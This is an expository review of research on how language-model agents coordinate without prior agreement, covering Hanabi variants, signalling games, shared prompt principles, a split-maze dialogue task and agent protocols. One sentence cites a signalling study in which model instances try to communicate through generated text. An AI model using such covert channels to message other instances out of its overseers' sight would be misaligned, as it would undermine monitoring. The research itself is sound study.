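An earlier study, *LLM-Coordination* (Agashe, Fan and colleagues, 2023), reached a more favourable conclusion. It tested GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and Mixtral 8x7B in four cooperative games and found language-model agents "robust to unseen partners". In Overcooked, GPT-4-turbo roughly matched agents trained by self-play. When paired with networks that imitate people, it usually did at least as well as agents trained to work with such partners.

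Their Hanabi results are less clear evidence of robustness. GPT-4-turbo averaged 13.66 points with itself, 15.00 with a level-1 agent from off-belief learning and 12.00 with a level-4 agent, over three games each. SAD fell from 23.66 with itself to 11.33 and 8.00 with the same two off-belief agents. GPT-4-turbo's score changed less across partners, but its score with itself was already much lower than SAD's. The off-belief agents average about 21 and 24 with their own kind, so both did far worse with GPT-4-turbo.

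The program around the model also affected performance. It gave the model the game's conventions as well as its rules, then prompted it to interpret its partner's last move and to check each answer before playing. Without the last two steps, GPT-4-turbo's score in another set of games fell from 13.33 to 4.33. Independent developers might not build the same program, so Hayler and colleagues kept theirs simple.

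In a small version of Hanabi with three colours, three ranks and one life, language-model agents scored well below the 7.7 points out of 9 that high-entropy training achieves. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro hinted "1" to point out a playable red card, but the hint also marked a useless yellow 1. GPT-5.2 assumed, as many human players do, that a partner marks only cards worth playing. It played the yellow card, and the team lost its only life and scored zero.

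### When the meaning of words helps

In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, nearly all the programs used action A for card 1 and action C for card 2. A method that ignores labels would get only the safe score of 8. The language models averaged 9.53 with unfamiliar partners because they put the letters and numbers in the same order.

Ordinary Tiny Hanabi has a single best code, which pairs A with card 2 and C with card 1. Some programs used it, while others followed the alphabet. They averaged 6.48 in cross-play, below the safe score of 8, even though a learner that ignores the alphabet has only one best code to find. Alphabetical order is also ambiguous in Cat and Dog. Some programs paired "cat" with "on", while others read "off" and "on" as 0 and 1 and paired "cat" with "off". The order also depends on the language, since *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German.

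Hayler and colleagues designed a lever game to isolate this conflict. One lever pays 1.01, slightly more than the rest, and another has a big red arrow pointing to it. Either works if both players choose it. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payoff and Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, so they failed to coordinate with each other.

Meaning helps more when it is part of the task. In the Hint–Guess game, the hinter knows which of its partner's cards is the target and must show one of its own cards as a hint. Each card has two features. If the hinter holds a card identical to the target, it shows that card. If it has no similar card, it can show one that clearly doesn't match any of the other options, and the partner can work out the target by exclusion. Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 always gave the hint a person would give when the situation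 called for an exact match, a similar card or exclusion. Some of them made mistakes only when a hint required both similarity and exclusion, and the pairs still won 92% of those games. Code agents did badly because their programs sorted the cards or used the cards' positions instead.

Focal points are options that stand out to everyone without any discussion. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 20 models with people on questions where the players only have to give the same answer. In the main comparison of Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss models, the models did about as well as participants in Amsterdam but clearly worse than those in Nottingham, where many of the best answers depended on culture. More reasoning did not help GPT-oss. Asking a mixed group of models to pick the most culturally relevant option raised their agreement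 to human level or above, so one shared sentence in the prompt can partly replace a prior agreement.

Models from the same family agreed more often. *For Your Eyes Only* (2026) offers similar evidence from a signalling study in which separate instances try to communicate through text they generate. On 30 word pairs where copies of a model succeeded every time by construction, messages from Gemini 3.1 Pro worked 70% of the time with gpt-oss-120b and 53% with Qwen 3.6 Plus.

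### Shared written principles

Hayler and colleagues propose that developers agree on a short text of general principles and include it in every agent's prompt. The researchers call this text a coordination-friendly definition, and it serves the same purpose as a learning rule.

The handwritten version rules out any policy that uses a signalling convention that could be replaced by an equivalent one, or that assigns roles the players could just as well swap. This is close to the idea behind Other-Play, but the model has to find the symmetries itself by reading the rules.

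The table shows average returns for text agents paired with copies of themselves. The percentages are failure rates. A failure is a return at or below a threshold set for each game. In Ad-Hoc Conventions, for example, the threshold is just below what the safe strategy earns.

| Game | Grok 4.1 Fast | Grok 4.1 Fast with principles | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 with principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | −0.75 (53%) | 5.00 (0%) | 4.50 (9%) | 5.00 (0%) |
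| Ad-Hoc Conventions | 95.80 (4%) | 50.00 (0%) | 82.71 (16%) | 50.00 (0%) |
| Tiny Hanabi | 7.38 (23%) | 8.22 (5%) | 8.92 (10%) | 7.64 (18%) |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | 7.80 (21%) | 7.78 (3%) | 7.88 (20%) | 7.20 (13%) |
| Brittle Bridge | −149.69 (14%) | −15.86 (30%) | −13.00 (10%) | −13.72 (10%) |

Across the nine games, the principles reduced the failure rate in six for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. In three of those five games, GPT-5.2's average return fell even though it failed less often. The largest drop was in Ad-Hoc Conventions, where both models gave up forming a code and showed the answer in every round, even when they had ten rounds to establish an arbitrary convention. In Brittle Bridge, where one player has to go first, Grok 4.1 Fast failed more often because each player waited for the other.

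For code agents, the principles raised the return between different models in Cat and Dog from −0.51 to 4.46, but they barely narrowed the gap between self-play and cross-play in most other games. In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, they lowered the return between models from 9.53 to 7.10 because they discouraged the alphabetical code that had worked well.

Examples of good play help less reliably than written principles. Hayler and colleagues paired Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 in Cat and Dog, with five games for each of the 16 combinations. The average score was 3.3 without help and 4.3 when the prompt included good play from three other games. With the written principles, every combination scored exactly 5.

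They also let a program search for better principles, using Cat and Dog and Brittle Bridge as the training games.

1. GPT-5.4 writes five candidate texts, each a single sentence.
2. In each of 20 rounds, the program picks one of the best texts so far, and GPT-5.4 usually adds, removes or rewords a point.
3. Grok 4.1 Fast supplies policies for the games, and a critic revises those that violate the new text.
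4. If the new text gives better cross-play than the old one in a quick test on one game, the program tests it on both. It keeps the text unless another is at least as good in both games and better in one.

The winning text is about a third as long as the handwritten one. It tells agents to prefer actions that make sense under several plausible interpretations by the partner. As a text agent, Grok 4.1 Fast did better with it than with the handwritten version, although the search had used only code agents. The gains in cross-play between different models were modest, and neither text helped in the small Hanabi game.

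### Agents that can talk

Language models already share a language in which they could agree on a convention, but they still have to notice that they need one.

Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, tested 32 models on six-by-six mazes. Each of two agents had a map with about half the cells hidden, and the two maps together showed the whole maze. The agents could write whatever they liked for up to 50 turns, but both had to agree on every move. Most of the models could solve at least part of such a maze alone. About a third did worse when one agent received both half-maps, while nearly all did worse when two copies of a model had one each and had to talk.

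One pair of Grok 3 agents failed because the first gave positions as row and column without saying so, and the second read them as column and row. The mismatch was not apparent at first because the start and the goal, at (1,1) and (5,5), have the same coordinates in both systems.

OpenAI's o3 avoided such errors by defining a coordinate system in its first message and asking for the cells it could not see. Paired with the weaker GPT-4.1-mini, it covered an average of 77% of the route when it spoke first and 62% when it spoke second, because it tended to copy the style of whoever began. In another test, having o3 write only the opening message before a weaker model took over still improved the result considerably. Bringing o3 in after several exchanges between weak models helped less. A convention is evidently easiest to set before partners start using different ones.

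Discussion can still help agents a great deal. In a negotiation game described in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), it raised the players' joint efficiency under competitive conditions from 18% to 63%. The players' interests partly conflicted, so some of the gain may have come from bargaining rather than from a better shared understanding.

### Agreeing on what to send

Developers can specify what agents' messages contain instead of letting the agents talk freely. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) compares two simple formats, in which an agent sends either the action it rates highest or a probability for each action.

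A short example shows what the first format loses. Alice knows two bits, $b_1$ and $b_3$, and Bob knows $b_2$. Each bit is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the probability that the right answer is "yes" is

$$0.5 + 0.20\,b_1 + 0.15\,b_1b_2 + 0.10\,b_1b_2b_3.$$

Suppose $b_1$ and $b_3$ are +1 and $b_2$ is −1. The probability is then 0.45, so the better answer is "no".

1. Alice does not know $b_2$, so the last two terms average out and her estimate is 0.70. She proposes "yes".
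2. Bob can tell from this that $b_1$ is +1. Using his own bit, he estimates 0.55 and also proposes "yes".
3. If Bob sends only "yes", Alice learns nothing, because he would have said the same with the opposite bit. She stays with "yes".
4. If he sends 0.55, she can infer his bit, calculate 0.45 and switch to "no".

With these weights, agents that exchange only actions end up with the worse answer a quarter of the time, however long they continue.

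The second format works only if the numbers are calibrated, meaning that events given a probability of 0.7 happen about 70% of the time. If Bob were overconfident and sent 0.80, Alice would mistake it for 0.85, which stands for the opposite bit.

Shi and colleagues then ran the maze task with GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini. Asking the models to state probabilities helped GPT-4.1-mini slightly and did not help the other three. They therefore trained a small network on 100 mazes to correct each message before passing it on. After four rounds of messages, these corrections at least doubled the share of mazes each model solved. With GPT-5.4-nano, a simple rule did about as well as the network. The rule replaced predictions of "up" or "left", which are correct only 3% of the time in these mazes, with an even split between "down" and "right". With GPT-5, the network did slightly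 better than the rule.

When GPT-4.1-mini or GPT-5.4-nano received its partner's full response instead, it solved almost no mazes. GPT-5.4-nano solves more than 85% of them when it sees the whole map, so the difficulty lay in using what the partner wrote. This test counts only complete solutions, while Davidson and colleagues gave credit for partial routes, so the two sets of scores are not comparable.

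The correction requires more prior agreement than a message format does, because developers need records of agents working through the same kind of task with known answers. Agents meeting as strangers would not have these records.

### What communication protocols settle

Industry protocols cover a different part of the agreement. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises how an agent reaches tools and data. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) describes MCP as defining what an agent can do but not how agents should interact. Google's Agent to Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents describe themselves, delegate tasks and track progress. According to *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), existing security work on A2A deals with verifying who an agent is, but nobody has yet addressed whether what an agent says in a negotiation makes strategic sense. Two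 agents could also exchange valid A2A messages and still disagree about whether the 1 in (1,2) is a row or a column.

A protocol designed for one task can specify more details in advance. In a scheduling task in *MASBench* (2026), five agents first report roughly when they are free, then propose exact times, and finally vote. Each phase has a fixed data format. The format for proposals lists day, start and end in a set order, which prevents a mix-up like the one over coordinates.

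Davidson and colleagues doubt that such protocols can cover open-ended cooperation, because nobody can write one in advance for every situation or force other developers' agents to follow it. The same objection applies to shared principles, though a few general sentences are easier to adopt than a protocol for every task.
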